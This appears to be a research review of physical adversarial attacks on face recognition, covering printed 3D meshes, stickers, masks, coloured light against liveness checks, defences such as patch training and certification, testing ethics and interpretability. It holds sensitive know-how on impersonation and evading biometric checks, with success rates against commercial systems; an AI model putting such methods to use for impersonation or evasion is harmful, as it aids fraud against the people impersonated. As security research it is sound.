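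AT3D instead uses a 3D morphable model, which describes a face by how it differs from a base face:

S* = S + B_id · α + B_exp · β

T* = T + B_tex · τ

S and T are the base shape and colours. B_id, B_exp and B_tex list ways real faces differ in identity, expression and colouring. The attacker chooses only how much of each to mix in, using 80 numbers in α, 64 in β and 80 in τ. Changing one of these 224 numbers moves or recolours many points together, so the surface stays smooth and looks like part of a face.

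GenAP restricts its search for a similar reason, but its free pixel search did fool the network it was using. The free mesh search, which moves single points, often failed to fool the network used to compute the mesh. For meshes covering the eyes and computed on a network called ResNet50, it achieved impersonation on ResNet50 in 65.00% of cases, compared with 99.00% when the search chose the coefficients instead. This supports the researchers' explanation that the free search gets stuck.

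The next table shows how well patches and meshes computed on ResNet50 performed against a commercial recognition service. The researchers pasted or rendered them onto photographs of 400 pairs of people and did not print any of them.

| What the attacker changed | Eyes | Eyes and nose | Respirator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels of a flat patch, with EOT | 13.25% | 43.00% | 4.25% |
| Every point of a mesh | 26.50% | 71.25% | 26.50% |
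| Colour coefficients only | 42.50% | 78.00% | 36.00% |
| Shape coefficients only | 43.50% | 80.25% | 34.00% |
| Shape and colour coefficients | 52.50% | 88.50% | 44.25% |

Shape and colour contribute about equally, and using both adds roughly eight to ten points. But changing only the colours gives most of the advantage over flat patches, so relief explains only part of it. That part is hard to isolate because the search starts from the target's coefficients, so the colour-only meshes may have some of the target's shape. The flat patches were also limited to changing each pixel by at most 40 steps out of 255.

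In another digital test, meshes that started from the attacker's own face fooled the commercial service in 41.50% of cases. Starting from the target's face, posed to fit the attacker, raised this to 84.75%. Much of the success may therefore come from simply making the attacker look more like the target.

Shaped objects beat flat patches against the commercial service and most of the networks in this study, but flat patches sometimes did better. On CosFace, flat patches over the eyes and nose succeeded in 86.50% of cases, compared with 78.75% for the full AT3D meshes. For the respirator, the figures were 36.25% for flat patches and 20.75% for meshes.

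### Why relief helps against anti-spoofing

Many face recognition systems also run an anti-spoofing check to make sure that a live, bare face is in front of the camera. This check can detect a flat piece of paper. A depth sensor measures a smooth surface where there should be an eye socket and the side of a nose, and even an ordinary photograph may show the wrong shading or a visible edge. A 3D-printed object that follows the shape of the face avoids some of these signs, and AT3D's meshes have relief that resembles a real face.

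The Face3DAdv glasses change the colours of the face but hardly alter its depth. They passed a commercial live-detection service in 85.52% of cases, while GenAP's passed in 5.11%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the nearly unchanged depth. That is plausible, but the service received pictures and the researchers didn't know how it worked, so its results may have depended on something else, such as how well the glasses blended into the face.

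### Printed meshes against commercial systems

The physical tests of AT3D used 50 pairs of attackers and targets. They covered recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, as well as two phones and two automated surveillance systems, with access control among the uses shown. Each of the four devices had to accept both the identity and the face as genuine. Yang doesn't say which result belongs to which company, or who made the devices.

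| System | What it checks | Result with the printed mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition service 1 | Identity | Average similarity to the target 82.45, up from 22.21 |
| Recognition service 2 | Identity | 84.20, up from 8.50 |
| Recognition service 3 | Identity | 74.87, up from 24.09 |
| Four anti-spoofing services | Live face | Passed 46, 48, 41 and 48 times out of 50 |
| Device 1 | Both | Passed 23 times out of 50 |
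| Device 2 | Both | Passed 6 times out of 10 |
| Device 3 | Both | Passed 7 times out of 10 |
| Device 4 | Both | Passed 3 times out of 10 |

The similarities are averages on a scale of 0 to 100, so they don't show how many wearers each service would have accepted. The device counts are easier to interpret. Across all four, the attack succeeded in 39 of 80 attempts. That is serious for black-box systems on sale to the public, though the success rate is much lower than the results on the anti-spoofing services alone would suggest. With ten attempts per device, chance could explain the difference between three successes and seven.

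Some later surveys describe AT3D incorrectly. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, reports that AT3D had success rates above 90% in real-world tests, but the rate was well below that on every device tested. The figure may come from the tests on anti-spoofing services, where the meshes passed 183 of 200 checks (91.5%).

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* also cites a comparison in which 3D objects succeeded in 85% of cases under varied conditions and flat patches in 67%. Because the survey misreports AT3D's success rate, these numbers need checking against the original study. *Face De-Identification* (2026), another survey, presents Face3DAdv as an extension of AT3D, but Face3DAdv came first.

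### What an ordinary mask can do

An attacker can also print a copy of someone's face without optimising anything. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) mention a $200 3D-printed mask of the artist Leo Selvaggio that lets buyers appear to cameras as him. They expect it to get past most biometric scanners, even though it looks creepy to people and the wearer's eyes tend not to line up with the holes.

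*UiAs* (2026), a study of a new anti-spoofing method, reports tests of high-quality masks. For each system, one person enrolled with their real face, and another wore a mask that copied its shape and appearance. On 12 phone and tablet models, three from each of four manufacturers, the masks unlocked the device in 36.67 to 83.33% of attempts, averaging 64.17%. Conventional flat attacks failed on all of these devices.

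These rates aren't directly comparable to AT3D's 39 successes in 80 attempts, because the devices differ and AT3D covers only part of the face. But they show that an accurate copy of the target's face often succeeds on its own, which makes it harder to tell why AT3D works. Its meshes start from the target's face, so they may succeed partly by exploiting a weakness of the networks and partly by resembling the target.

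A simple control would help separate the two explanations. The researchers could print the target's eyes and nose without optimising them and have the same wearers test the prints on the same devices. The published results for the devices do not compare an unoptimised mesh with AT3D's. The corridor test of the fabric masks did include a similar control, using masks printed with a stranger's face.

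### Costs and successors

AT3D needs a new mesh for each pair of wearer and target. The attacker photographs the wearer, computes the mesh, has it printed in colour and sticks it to the wearer's face. *Adversarial Camouflage* argues that everyday users can't use the method because it requires specialised printing and a precise fit. Testing is also laborious. On three of the four devices, the researchers had to enter the targets' records one at a time, which is partly why they tried only ten pairs on those devices.

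The cost of printing may matter less to a determined impostor, who needs one mesh for each target, than to someone who just wants to avoid being tracked and would have to wear a mesh every day. AT3D's main tests concern impersonation, so they don't show how well the mesh would hide its wearer.

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the printed AT3D tests. Several newer attacks keep the 3D modelling but drop the printed object. *ProjAttacker* (Liu, 2025) computes a 3D texture and projects it onto the face with light. Its simulation includes skin reflection and in-camera processing, which distort the projected texture much as printing errors distort a paper patch. The attacker doesn't have to wear anything on the face, but a projector has to be pointed at it.

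*AEGIS* (2025) runs the attack entirely in software and uses it for protection. A thief could use a realistic 3D avatar of someone to pass a remote identity check, even one that asks the customer to turn their head, because the thief can render the avatar from any side. AEGIS changes the avatar's colours so that recognisers no longer match it to the person it depicts. As with the turtle, the software traces each correction from the rendered picture back to the colours on the object. Nobody has to print the result, so fit and printer colour errors don't affect the attack.

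*Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a reflection instead. It adapts Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden image so that it seems to float in front of the audience. In the attack, the reflected image appears between the camera and the face. An attacker can change the image during the check by adjusting the display that produces it, which is impossible with a finished print. This could matter when a system asks for an action, such as moving, to prove that the person is live.

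## How far do the results hold outside the laboratory and against defences?

Most of the physical tests took place under controlled conditions with a handful of volunteers, often the researchers themselves. Other people may still want to rely on the results. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) report in *Ethical Testing in the Real World* that advocates had approached several of them about using such attacks in high-risk situations. Someone who wrongly believes a hat hides them from a camera may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

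### Seven papers and their volunteers

Albert and colleagues examined only the physical tests in seven papers on worn objects, paying particular attention to the papers with wide press coverage.

| Object | People tested | What the paper tells about them |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch against a person detector | Not reported | Nothing |
| Infrared cap (*Invisible Mask*) | 1 | Nothing |
| Hat sticker (*AdvHat*) | 10 | Age, gender |
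| T-shirt | 5 | Gender |
| Another T-shirt | 1 | Nothing |
| Eyeglass frames of 2016 | 3 | Age, gender, race |
| Glasses that trigger a flaw planted during training | 5 | Nothing |

*AdvHat* has the largest sample of the seven. Albert and colleagues count it among the papers that present their attacks as "real world" or "practical", and its title contains the words "real-world". Komkov and Petiushko, who wrote the paper, were more careful in the text, where they called their four-person test of other poses and lighting "crucially small".

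Even a perfect result on ten people leaves a lot open. Suppose an attack fails on a share q of the population. The chance that it works on everyone in a random sample of n people is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Even if an attack works on everyone tested, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 95% with one person tested, 63% with three, 45% with five and 26% with ten (at 95% confidence). The samples also weren't random, since many of the volunteers were the researchers or their friends and colleagues.

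None of the seven papers discusses consent or approval by an ethics board, which US law requires for research on people. The omission matters more for *AdvHat*, whose wearers included children aged 5 and 8, than for studies in which researchers tested on themselves. Only the infrared paper discusses possible harm to participants.

Albert and colleagues also object to claims that go beyond the tests. The patch paper in the first row concludes that security systems with similar detectors might be vulnerable, but it is unclear who took part in its printed test or how the researchers controlled the test.

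Three of the seven papers in the critique are about hiding from person detectors, not face recognisers, and a selection that favours press coverage may not represent the field. Albert and colleagues also didn't test whether the results differ between groups of people, and they argue that readers can't tell whether such differences matter. For some attacks, there are signs that they do. In the ten-person test, the ordinary eyeglass frames always failed to hide one of the three wearers, and the two young children in *AdvHat* had lower similarities than the adults before anyone put the sticker on.

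### Have later studies tested more people?

Physical tests have not clearly grown in size over time. Two of the larger ones date from 2021, when Zolfi and colleagues had 30 people walk down a corridor in fabric masks, and 2023, when Yang used 50 pairs of people for AT3D. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes its test as one of the most extensive for privacy protection, and it used 20 people, three patterns and 1,120 photographs. Petrelli and colleagues used 14 people.

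Reporting on consent has improved in at least one case. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), a study of physical patches in a black-box setting, reports that its participants gave full consent.

The *Ghost Attack* team photographed existing pictures of faces on a laptop screen rather than live people, which makes the test easier to repeat. They argue that using live people wouldn't change the conclusions, because recognisers still matched the photographed faces well and the anti-spoofing models wrongly rejected fewer than 6.67% of the genuine ones. This shows that photographing a screen had little effect on the software, but it is weaker evidence about a live person, whose head has depth and moves while the attacker tries to keep a reflection lined up with it.

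### Newer recognisers and a commercial camera

*Adversarial Camouflage* gives some idea of how much the attack's success depends on the age of the recogniser. The attack paints stripes or chevrons on the face. The attacker computes only their width, angle and colours, and the same pattern has to work for everybody. The team used ten recognisers, including three transformers, a newer type of network found in several current models.

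In simulated pictures with colours restricted to a fixed palette, the best chevrons reduced a FaceNet model's accuracy to 3.7%. IResNet50, a newer network, still recognised 83% of faces under the chevrons that worked best against it, and TransFace, a transformer, recognised 71%. Without the colour restriction, the lowest accuracies were 0.6% for FaceNet, 53% for IResNet50 and 36% for TransFace. A success rate measured on FaceNet alone may therefore be of little use for predicting how well an attack works on newer systems.

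The team found that the simulation overestimated how well the patterns work on real faces. But it generally ranked patterns and recognisers in the right order, so it is useful for choosing what to test on people.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a deployed commercial face recognition camera whose internals they couldn't inspect. Instead of printing a patch, they showed it on a phone that the volunteer held near the mouth. They optimised each patch at high resolution using ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace together. Because these networks take small images, the software shrank the patch at every step by replacing each block of pixels with its median value.

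Five volunteers took part. For each method, every volunteer had five personal patches and tried each one five times.

| Pattern on the phone | Share of trials in which the camera failed to give the right identity |
|---|---|
| New method, with a penalty on total variation | 56% |
| New method, without the penalty | 48% |
| Zolfi and colleagues' mask method | 28% |
| Two other earlier methods | 24% each |

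All of these rates are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each were calculated from 25 results. If the team counted each patch once instead of counting each trial, 56% means 14 of 25 patches.

In Leonenkova and colleagues' results, the screen pattern made with the smoothness penalty did better on the camera than the one made without it, and also lowered the similarity further on both of the other recognisers. This isn't surprising, because a lens blurs fine detail on a screen too. They nevertheless present not needing the penalty as an advantage of screens over paper, since a screen has no printing errors. The comparison with the fabric mask designed by Zolfi and colleagues is also unfair, because a phone covers much less of the face.

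The researchers say that a black, white or randomly patterned screen didn't stop the camera from recognising the person, but give no figures for this control. They also didn't test the manufacturer's own defences. On Face++, the similarity between the plain and the patched picture stayed above 0.75 for every method, so it is unclear whether any of them would have made Face++ fail.

These tests show that attacks on commercial systems were still possible in 2026, but not how well a hat sticker or printed glasses would work against a current phone. The camera's make and age are also unknown.

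### What the attacker has to know

An attacker outside the laboratory usually doesn't have the model's weights. *FACESEC* (2021) measured how much that matters by giving a simulated attacker different amounts of information about five systems. The systems used VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers.

The attacker first trains a substitute network, copying the target's design if they know it and combining the other four designs if they don't. They train it on the target's training photographs if they know them, and otherwise on different photographs of the same people. They then compute the pattern on the substitute and try it on the target. The table shows how often eyeglass frames hid the wearer from a system with a fixed list of 100 people.

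| Target | Knows neither | Knows the training photographs | Knows the network design | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 6% | 6% | 44% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 9% | 12% | 44% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |

Knowing the design helped a lot, but knowing the training photographs helped very little. The gap was even larger for stickers on the cheeks and forehead tested on FaceNet, with 92% for the design and 1% for the photographs.

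Shared weights may also help explain this gap. The researchers built each fixed-list system by adding a final layer for the 100 names to a publicly available network. If they built the substitutes the same way, an attacker who knew the design also started from the same trained weights as the target. The result would still matter in practice, because companies often build on public models, but a company that trains the same design from scratch might be safer than the table suggests.

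*FACESEC* also reports that open systems, which compare embeddings, are more vulnerable than systems with fixed lists, but its results show this for worn objects and not for every attack. When the attacker knew neither the design nor the training photographs, the success rate of eyeglass frames rose from 23% on the fixed-list version of VGGFace to 79% on the open version, and from 13% to 54% on FaceNet. Stickers and face masks were also more successful against open systems. Faint changes to the whole picture were less successful, falling from 40% to 26% on VGGFace and from 83% to 55% on FaceNet.

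The threshold probably explains part of the difference. The open systems used a threshold so strict that they would wrongly accept only one stranger in a thousand, which makes dodging easier. The comparison covers only dodging, so it doesn't show that impersonating someone is easier on open systems.

In *FACESEC*, the pattern that worked most reliably across wearers was a coarse grid of 16 by 8 colours on a face mask. When 20 people shared one pattern and the attacker had full knowledge of the fixed-list system, the mask still hid them in 56 to 91% of cases. The rate for eyeglass frames dropped to 2 to 8% on the three ArcFace systems. These results agree with the corridor test of the fabric mask, although *FACESEC* used only digital simulations.

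### What people in the industry worry about

High success rates in the laboratory are a poor guide to which attacks companies fear. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, using their own attack, AdvColor, and a survey of 40 people who work in the industry.

In AdvColor, the attacker holds up an ordinary printed photograph of the victim to the camera instead of wearing an object. The attacker shines coloured light on the photograph to make the anti-spoofing check accept it as a live face. This requires finding only three numbers, the strengths of red, green and blue, which the attacker does by trial and error from the system's accept or reject answers. The lamp and tripod in the test cost less than $38.

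Without the coloured light, 7% of the printed photographs passed CDCN++, a widely used anti-spoofing model. In the best arrangement of lamp and camera, 96% passed. 88% passed the whole system, which also checks picture quality and matches the face.

Success rates were far lower on two commercial anti-spoofing models. Of 500 photographs taken under coloured light, 10.6% passed one model and 3.2% passed the other. Some of the drop occurred because the team couldn't send these models enough pictures to tune the colours. Ordinary features of the products also hindered the attack. Photographs had to include the area around the face, which made the edges of the paper visible, and one system rejected many pictures because of the unusual lighting.

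Respondents to the survey saw examples of different attacks with their reported performance. Of the 40, 78% considered visible attacks more harmful than faint changes to an image file, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. They cared most about whether the equipment is cheap and whether an attacker can produce many attacks quickly. They ranked patches among the three most harmful kinds, but saw them as less of a threat than coloured light because a patch needs careful computation and the right position on the face.

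So the perceived threat differs from the measured threat. Academic work has often treated invisibility as what makes an attack dangerous, but the respondents thought almost the opposite. They also rated AdvColor as the most threatening attack, although it rarely got past the two commercial models.

The survey by Cao and colleagues is only modest evidence. They recruited anonymous people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to rate the researchers' own attack against its rivals. Half the respondents said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks, but their answers don't measure how often such attacks succeed.

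### Training on covered faces

The defence with the best test results for worn objects is to train the network on attacked faces. Until 2019 the attacks used in training were usually faint changes to the whole picture. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested how well this training protects against the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues. They used a VGGFace network that chose from a fixed list of ten people, and added the frames in software.

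Networks trained with the older method were less than 40% accurate against strong versions of the attack. They also recognised fewer than 70% of unaltered faces, compared with 99% for the original network. Another defence, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and takes the most frequent answer. Its accuracy was below 20% even against fairly weak versions of the attack and often fell to nearly zero.

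Wu and colleagues replaced the faint changes with rectangles. Their training looks for the network settings θ that minimise

E_{(x, y)} [ max_{r, δ} L(f_θ(x + M_r · δ), y) ]

- x is a photograph and y is the right name.
- r is the position of a rectangle, M_r is a stencil that is 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere, and δ is the change of colour inside.
- L measures how wrong the network's answer is.

The inner part searches for the most harmful rectangle, as an attacker would, and the outer part adjusts the network to cope with it. Searching over positions and colours together would take too long, so the software first slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture to find where it does most harm, then computes a harmful pattern for that position. Moving the rectangle five pixels at a time across a 224 by 224 pixel picture gives about 2,000 positions. A faster version uses gradients to select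 30 promising positions and tries only those.

The rectangles cover about 10% of the picture and the eyeglass frames 6.5%. Although the network never trained on eyeglass shapes, it recognised people wearing the frames far more often than networks using either older defence did. Wu and colleagues show this result as a curve, and *FACESEC*, which Tong and Vorobeychik also co-wrote, later put the improvement at 80%.

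The figures for square patches are more exact, giving the share of faces that each network still recognised correctly with a patch of a given size.

| Share of the picture covered | No defence | Older training with faint changes | Randomised smoothing | Training on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.30% | 94.15% | 98.83% | 99.30% |
| 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 61.99% | 98.72% |
| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 36.26% | 97.83% |
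| 15% | 19.41% | 28.85% | 33.80% | 97.18% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 24.68% | 81.24% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 16.02% | 24.19% |

Training a classifier on rectangles barely reduces its accuracy on ordinary images. This defence works well against patches that cover up to 15% of the picture, but mostly fails against patches that cover a quarter of it. The older defences made small patches more effective.

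Larger objects can therefore get around this defence, as *FACESEC* confirmed by retraining all five fixed-list systems on rectangles. The retrained VGGFace stayed above 70% accurate against eyeglass frames and stickers, but patterned face masks still succeeded in more than 70% of cases on four of the five systems. On the fifth, FaceNet, the masks' success rate fell from 100% to 24%, though the retraining protected FaceNet less well against frames and stickers.

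The training doesn't help against faint changes either. When the attacker could change every colour value by up to 4 out of 255, the undefended network recognised 1.7% of faces and the retrained one 1.1%. Wu and colleagues accept this because they assume that the attacker can alter only a small part of the scene.

They also argue that software tests are harder on the defence than real attacks, since a real attacker also has to deal with printing errors and changing views. This is reasonable for flat patches, but it doesn't cover lamps that spread light over the whole face or 3D-printed objects that change its shape. The tests also used only ten celebrities, so they don't show how well the training works for a system that compares embeddings of millions of people.

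### Finding the patch and removing it

An operator can leave the recogniser unchanged and check images for suspicious patterns before passing them to it. Wu and colleagues mention SentiNet, a 2018 detector of physical attacks, but they consider detection a weaker goal than robustness. Even a perfect detector wouldn't identify the person in the image.

How much detecting a suspicious pattern helps depends on the attacker's aim. At a locked door, the system can stop an impersonator by refusing entry to anyone with such a pattern. With a surveillance camera, a warning doesn't identify a person who is trying to avoid recognition, but it may bring a guard, which could be worse for that person than being recognised.

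A detector might cut out the part of the picture that most influences the recogniser's answer and paste it onto photographs of other people. If the recogniser then identifies them all as the same person, the part is probably an attack. This is difficult with faces because real eyes also carry a lot of information about identity. In Xiao and colleagues' control test, pasting the region around one person's eyes onto another's photograph fooled CosFace in more than a third of cases. A detector of this kind could easily flag an ordinary face.

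Masking defences paint over the suspicious area and run the recogniser on the rest. In the corridor test of the fabric masks, painting a plain blue mask over the pattern in the footage brought recognition most of the way back to the level of bare faces. This is a rough indication that, if the software located the pattern perfectly, masking would undo most of the pattern's effect but not the effect of covering the face.

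Locating the pattern is the hard part, because a tie-dyed hat or a printed scarf could look just as suspicious as an attack, and patterns made by a face generator are meant to resemble real features. AT3D's meshes and ordinary stickers in computed positions are even less conspicuous. *Face De-Identification* suggests that denoising software may neutralise a patch, but gives no measurements for worn objects.

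### Guarantees against any patch of a given size

The results for the defences above cover only attacks that someone has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within certain limits can change the classifier's answer for a given picture.

Randomised smoothing has a proven guarantee, but it covers only changes of limited overall size, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes in colour. Wu and colleagues found that it kept good accuracy with changes of up to 3 on this measure, when an undefended network had almost stopped working. Eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the picture contain about 9,800 colour values. If each one changes by half its range, on a scale from 0 to 1, the overall change is √9,800 × 0.5, or about 49. This is far larger than the guarantee covers, which fits the near-zero accuracy in the test.

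Voting can instead provide a guarantee against patches. If a picture is 112 pixels wide and a classifier uses only a vertical strip of 10 columns at a time, it gives one vote for each position of the strip, including those that wrap around the edge, for a total of 112. A sticker 20 pixels wide can touch at most 20 + 10 − 1 = 29 strips. In the worst case, all 29 votes move from the right name to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 58. If the right name leads by more than 58 votes, no sticker of that width can change the result, whatever its pattern or position.

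Such a defence also has difficulty with worn objects. In the same example, eyeglass frames 90 pixels wide would touch 99 of the 112 strips, so no lead could be large enough. Horizontal strips would work better against frames, but they would do little against a mask over the lower half of the face. A narrow strip may also show too little of a face for the classifier to recognise anyone reliably.

Open systems are a further gap, because they compare a similarity with a threshold, and a proof would have to show that no patch can push the similarity across that threshold in either direction. Wu and colleagues left open in 2019 whether anyone could certify robustness to their rectangles, and whether a certified defence would work as well in practice as their training. The physical attacks on faces described above weren't tried against a certified patch defence, so their success rate against one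 is unknown.

### Anti-spoofing

Anti-spoofing is mainly a defence against impersonation. It suits phones and doors, where the user cooperates and the system can refuse access. Someone who only wants to avoid being recognised gains nothing by failing the check at a door. Anti-spoofing is harder to use in a crowd, where an operator can hardly treat everyone with a scarf or a face mask as an attacker.

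Liveness detection also works much better against some objects than others. It is usually designed to catch a photograph of a whole face. A small sticker leaves most of the real face visible and moving, so a check that asks the person to blink or turn may still accept it. AT3D's printed meshes got past commercial devices that checked for live faces on about half of the attempts.

The anti-spoofing model is also difficult to defend. Cao and colleagues tested ten existing defences against AdvColor, scoring how well each defended model separated real faces from fakes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The eight methods that strengthen a model or clean its input scored between 0.50 and 0.62 on a mixture of normal and coloured pictures. The other two, which detect adversarial pictures, scored 0.52 and 0.71.

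The team then trained a model specifically on coloured light, which raised the score to 0.79. When the attacker searched again for colours that fool the new model, 85% of the attacks succeeded, down from 100%. The search took more than 33,000 queries on average, up from about 24,000. Limiting the number of attempts might therefore protect a system better than the extra training, unless the attacker can practise on a copy.

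### Depth and infrared cameras

A depth sensor measures how far away each point of the face is, so it can easily distinguish a flat photograph from a head. A thin sticker on the forehead hardly changes the depth of the face, however, so the person still looks three-dimensional and can pass. To stop a sticker, the system would also have to use depth for recognition, by comparing the shape of the face with a stored one. A coloured pattern would then affect only part of the evidence. A printed mesh such as AT3D's can change both colour and shape, and its maker could in principle optimise it against both.

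An infrared camera records the face at wavelengths the attacker may not have designed the pattern for. Inks that differ strongly in visible light can look very similar in infrared, which would weaken a printed sticker. Caps fitted with infrared lamps are an exception, because the lamps would be even more conspicuous to an infrared camera and could also blind it.

Depth sensors are also vulnerable. Some project a known pattern of light onto the face and calculate distances from how the pattern bends. *Face De-Identification* describes attacks that alter this pattern or project additional light over it, so that the system reconstructs the wrong shape.

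There is too little evidence to say how much these sensors help against worn objects. According to *Face De-Identification*, the field still lacks both standard tests that combine colour, infrared and depth, and studies of how well attacks still work after an operator changes the system or its threshold. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a review of attacks and defences on smartphones, finds that tests of defences also suffer from demographic bias and are run under controlled laboratory conditions. In 2020, Albert and colleagues made the same complaint about tests of attacks.

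## Why did these attacks not explain what the classifiers had learned?

In 2017, Lu and colleagues expected that a pattern able to fool a network from most distances and angles would show how networks represent images. Researchers have since made such patterns for hats, faces and toys, but have learned little about the networks from them. It is hard to say in words what makes the recogniser fail, even though anyone can look at the sticker on the hat.

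### What an interpretation would have to provide

An interpretation of an attack can provide up to three things:

1. a description of what the pattern looks like
2. a claim that the described feature causes the error
3. a successful prediction of new errors, made from that claim

Suppose a hat sticker shows two dark arcs. Saying that they look like eyebrows describes the sticker but doesn't explain why it works. A possible explanation is that eyebrow shapes above the eyes keep the system from matching the wearer. If so, a photograph of somebody's eyebrows stuck in the same place should also prevent a match, and equally dark shapes that don't look like eyebrows should be less effective. If both predictions hold, people have learned something about the recogniser that they can use without computing another pattern.

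Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that coming up with an interpretation is easy, but showing that it is useful is harder. A pattern may contain a shape that people can name but fool the network through something else, which the paper calls "hidden motifs".

The classifier recognised the turtle with its original texture every time, so the altered texture must have caused the errors. But an ordinary control like this tests the texture as a whole, so it doesn't show which feature of the texture was responsible.

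| Object | What it looks like | Feature proposed as the cause | Prediction of new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat sticker | Raised eyebrows, according to its makers | Eyebrows | None tested |
| Toaster patch | A toaster, to many viewers | Being more conspicuous to the network than real objects | None tested, and a picture of a real toaster did much worse |
| Turtle | A turtle with an altered texture | None | None |

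Xiao and colleagues used a face generator to make patches that look like parts of a face. The published tests measure how often the patches fooled the classifiers, but not which part of a patch caused the errors.

### The eyebrows on the hat

Komkov and Petiushko did try to interpret their hat sticker in a short passage of *AdvHat*. They write that it seems to show raised eyebrows. They believe the attack draws eyebrows because these are the most important feature in human face recognition, according to a review they cite, and that the eyebrows are raised because the sticker sits above the real ones.

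The idea is reasonable and fits their finding that the sticker always moved down towards the eyes when the software could move it. But the importance of eyebrows to people is weak evidence that a network relies on them, because it may use quite different parts of the picture.

The explanation also leaves out why a sticker that adds an important feature would make the wearer less recognisable. The network might treat the printed eyebrows as the wearer's own, so that their different shape makes the face a worse match. In that case, a stranger's eyebrows should hide the wearer better than a copy of the wearer's own. Or any strong dark shape in that place might disturb the embedding, and then it shouldn't matter whose eyebrows are printed, or whether the shape is eyebrows at all.

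*AdvHat* reports no test of this kind. A simple one would have needed only a few more printed stickers.

What the researchers saw may also have a more ordinary explanation. The total variation penalty favours broad, smooth shapes, and people easily see facial features in such shapes, especially just above a pair of eyes. This is also an inference, and the researchers did not test it in the paper.

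Later results on faces don't settle whether eyebrows play a part in these errors. Shen and colleagues found that the best places for three small stickers included at least one brow for each of three networks. This is weak evidence, because they chose three places out of five, two of which were brows, so nine of the ten possible sets include a brow. The fabric mask of Zolfi and colleagues covers neither brow, and the system still failed to identify 29 of its 30 wearers. Eyebrows are therefore not necessary for an error, though they could still be one cause among several.

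The mask study comes closest to testing a prediction about faces. Anyone could guess, without computing anything, that a mask printed with the lower half of a stranger's face would mislead a recogniser, and these masks did so far more than a plain blue one. But the team used them as controls, and the idea didn't come from studying the computed pattern. That pattern misled the recogniser even more, and its extra effect has no explanation in human terms.

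### The toaster and the turtle

To many people, the toaster patch looks like a shiny, distorted toaster in garish colours. The picture matches the answer that the patch produces, which is good evidence that computed patterns can sometimes mean something to people. Brown and colleagues don't discuss the resemblance in the text of their paper. They write only that people who notice such a patch may not understand its purpose and may see it as art.

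The patch's resemblance to a toaster doesn't fully explain why it works. The researchers also tested a picture of a real toaster, as a control to measure how good their attack was, and it did much worse than the patch. If looking like a toaster were enough, the picture should have worked about as well. The patch must therefore contain something more, but the experiment doesn't show what.

The patch disguised as a peace sign supports the same conclusion, since it kept much of its effect without an obvious toaster. However, traces of a toaster may have remained in the disguised patch.

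A single picture of a toaster is a weak control because another photograph might have worked better. Casper and colleagues ran a broader control by pasting photographs from randomly chosen target categories into other pictures. Each photograph covered a sixteenth of the picture, as their patches did. The classifier's average confidence in the pasted category was 0.0024, compared with 0.001 if it had spread its confidence evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet categories, so ordinary photographs of the target had almost no effect at this size.

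Brown and colleagues propose that the patch works because it is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. This may be right, but without knowing which colours or shapes are conspicuous to a network, nobody can use the explanation to choose a household object that would have the same effect.

Athalye and colleagues did not explain which marks on the turtle's texture lead to "rifle". The classifier also gave it labels such as "revolver" and "holster", a small clue that the texture contains something the network associates with guns in general. To find out what, somebody would have to isolate part of the texture and try it on another object.

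### Why the patterns are hard to read

Several factors probably contributed. The studies document some directly, and others are inferences from how the attacks work. No experiment has compared their importance.

The best documented reason is the pixel-by-pixel search. *AdvHat* optimises for a lower similarity and a smooth pattern, but not for a shape that people can name. Casper and colleagues observe that changes made pixel by pixel usually look like noise or a mild texture, and rarely lead to an insight that people can understand. Smoothness alone doesn't fix this. In their comparison, both methods penalised total variation, but patches computed pixel by pixel still contained finer patterns and less coherent objects than patches from an image generator.

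Dodging attacks may reveal even less about what a classifier has learned than impersonation attacks, because a dodger has no target whose features the pattern could show. The geometry of embeddings supports this inference. The cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions typically lies within about 1/√512 ≈ 0.044 of zero, so almost every direction is nearly unrelated to the wearer's stored embedding. Any of these directions would work for a dodger, while an impersonator has far less choice. This calculation is only a rough guide to a dodger's freedom, because the embeddings of real faces aren't spread evenly.

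Having a target doesn't guarantee a readable pattern, though. The turtle had one, and it still looks like a turtle.

A face recogniser's output is also harder to interpret than an object classifier's. An object classifier has an output called "toaster", while a face recogniser produces an embedding, whose entries have no names because training doesn't assign them any. Even if a researcher found that a sticker mainly changes the 37th entry, they still wouldn't know what the sticker means. It is an inference, however, that the lack of names kept researchers from understanding the stickers.

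The hat sticker is also made for one wearer and one network, so some of its pattern may reflect that wearer's face or a quirk of that network. There is some direct evidence that quirks of single networks hide readable features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes computed for one picture on different networks reveals two types of features that people can easily recognise. Presumably, averaging cancels each network's quirks and leaves what the networks share. The paper also reports that the part of the change along the contours fooled networks much more effectively than the part in the background.

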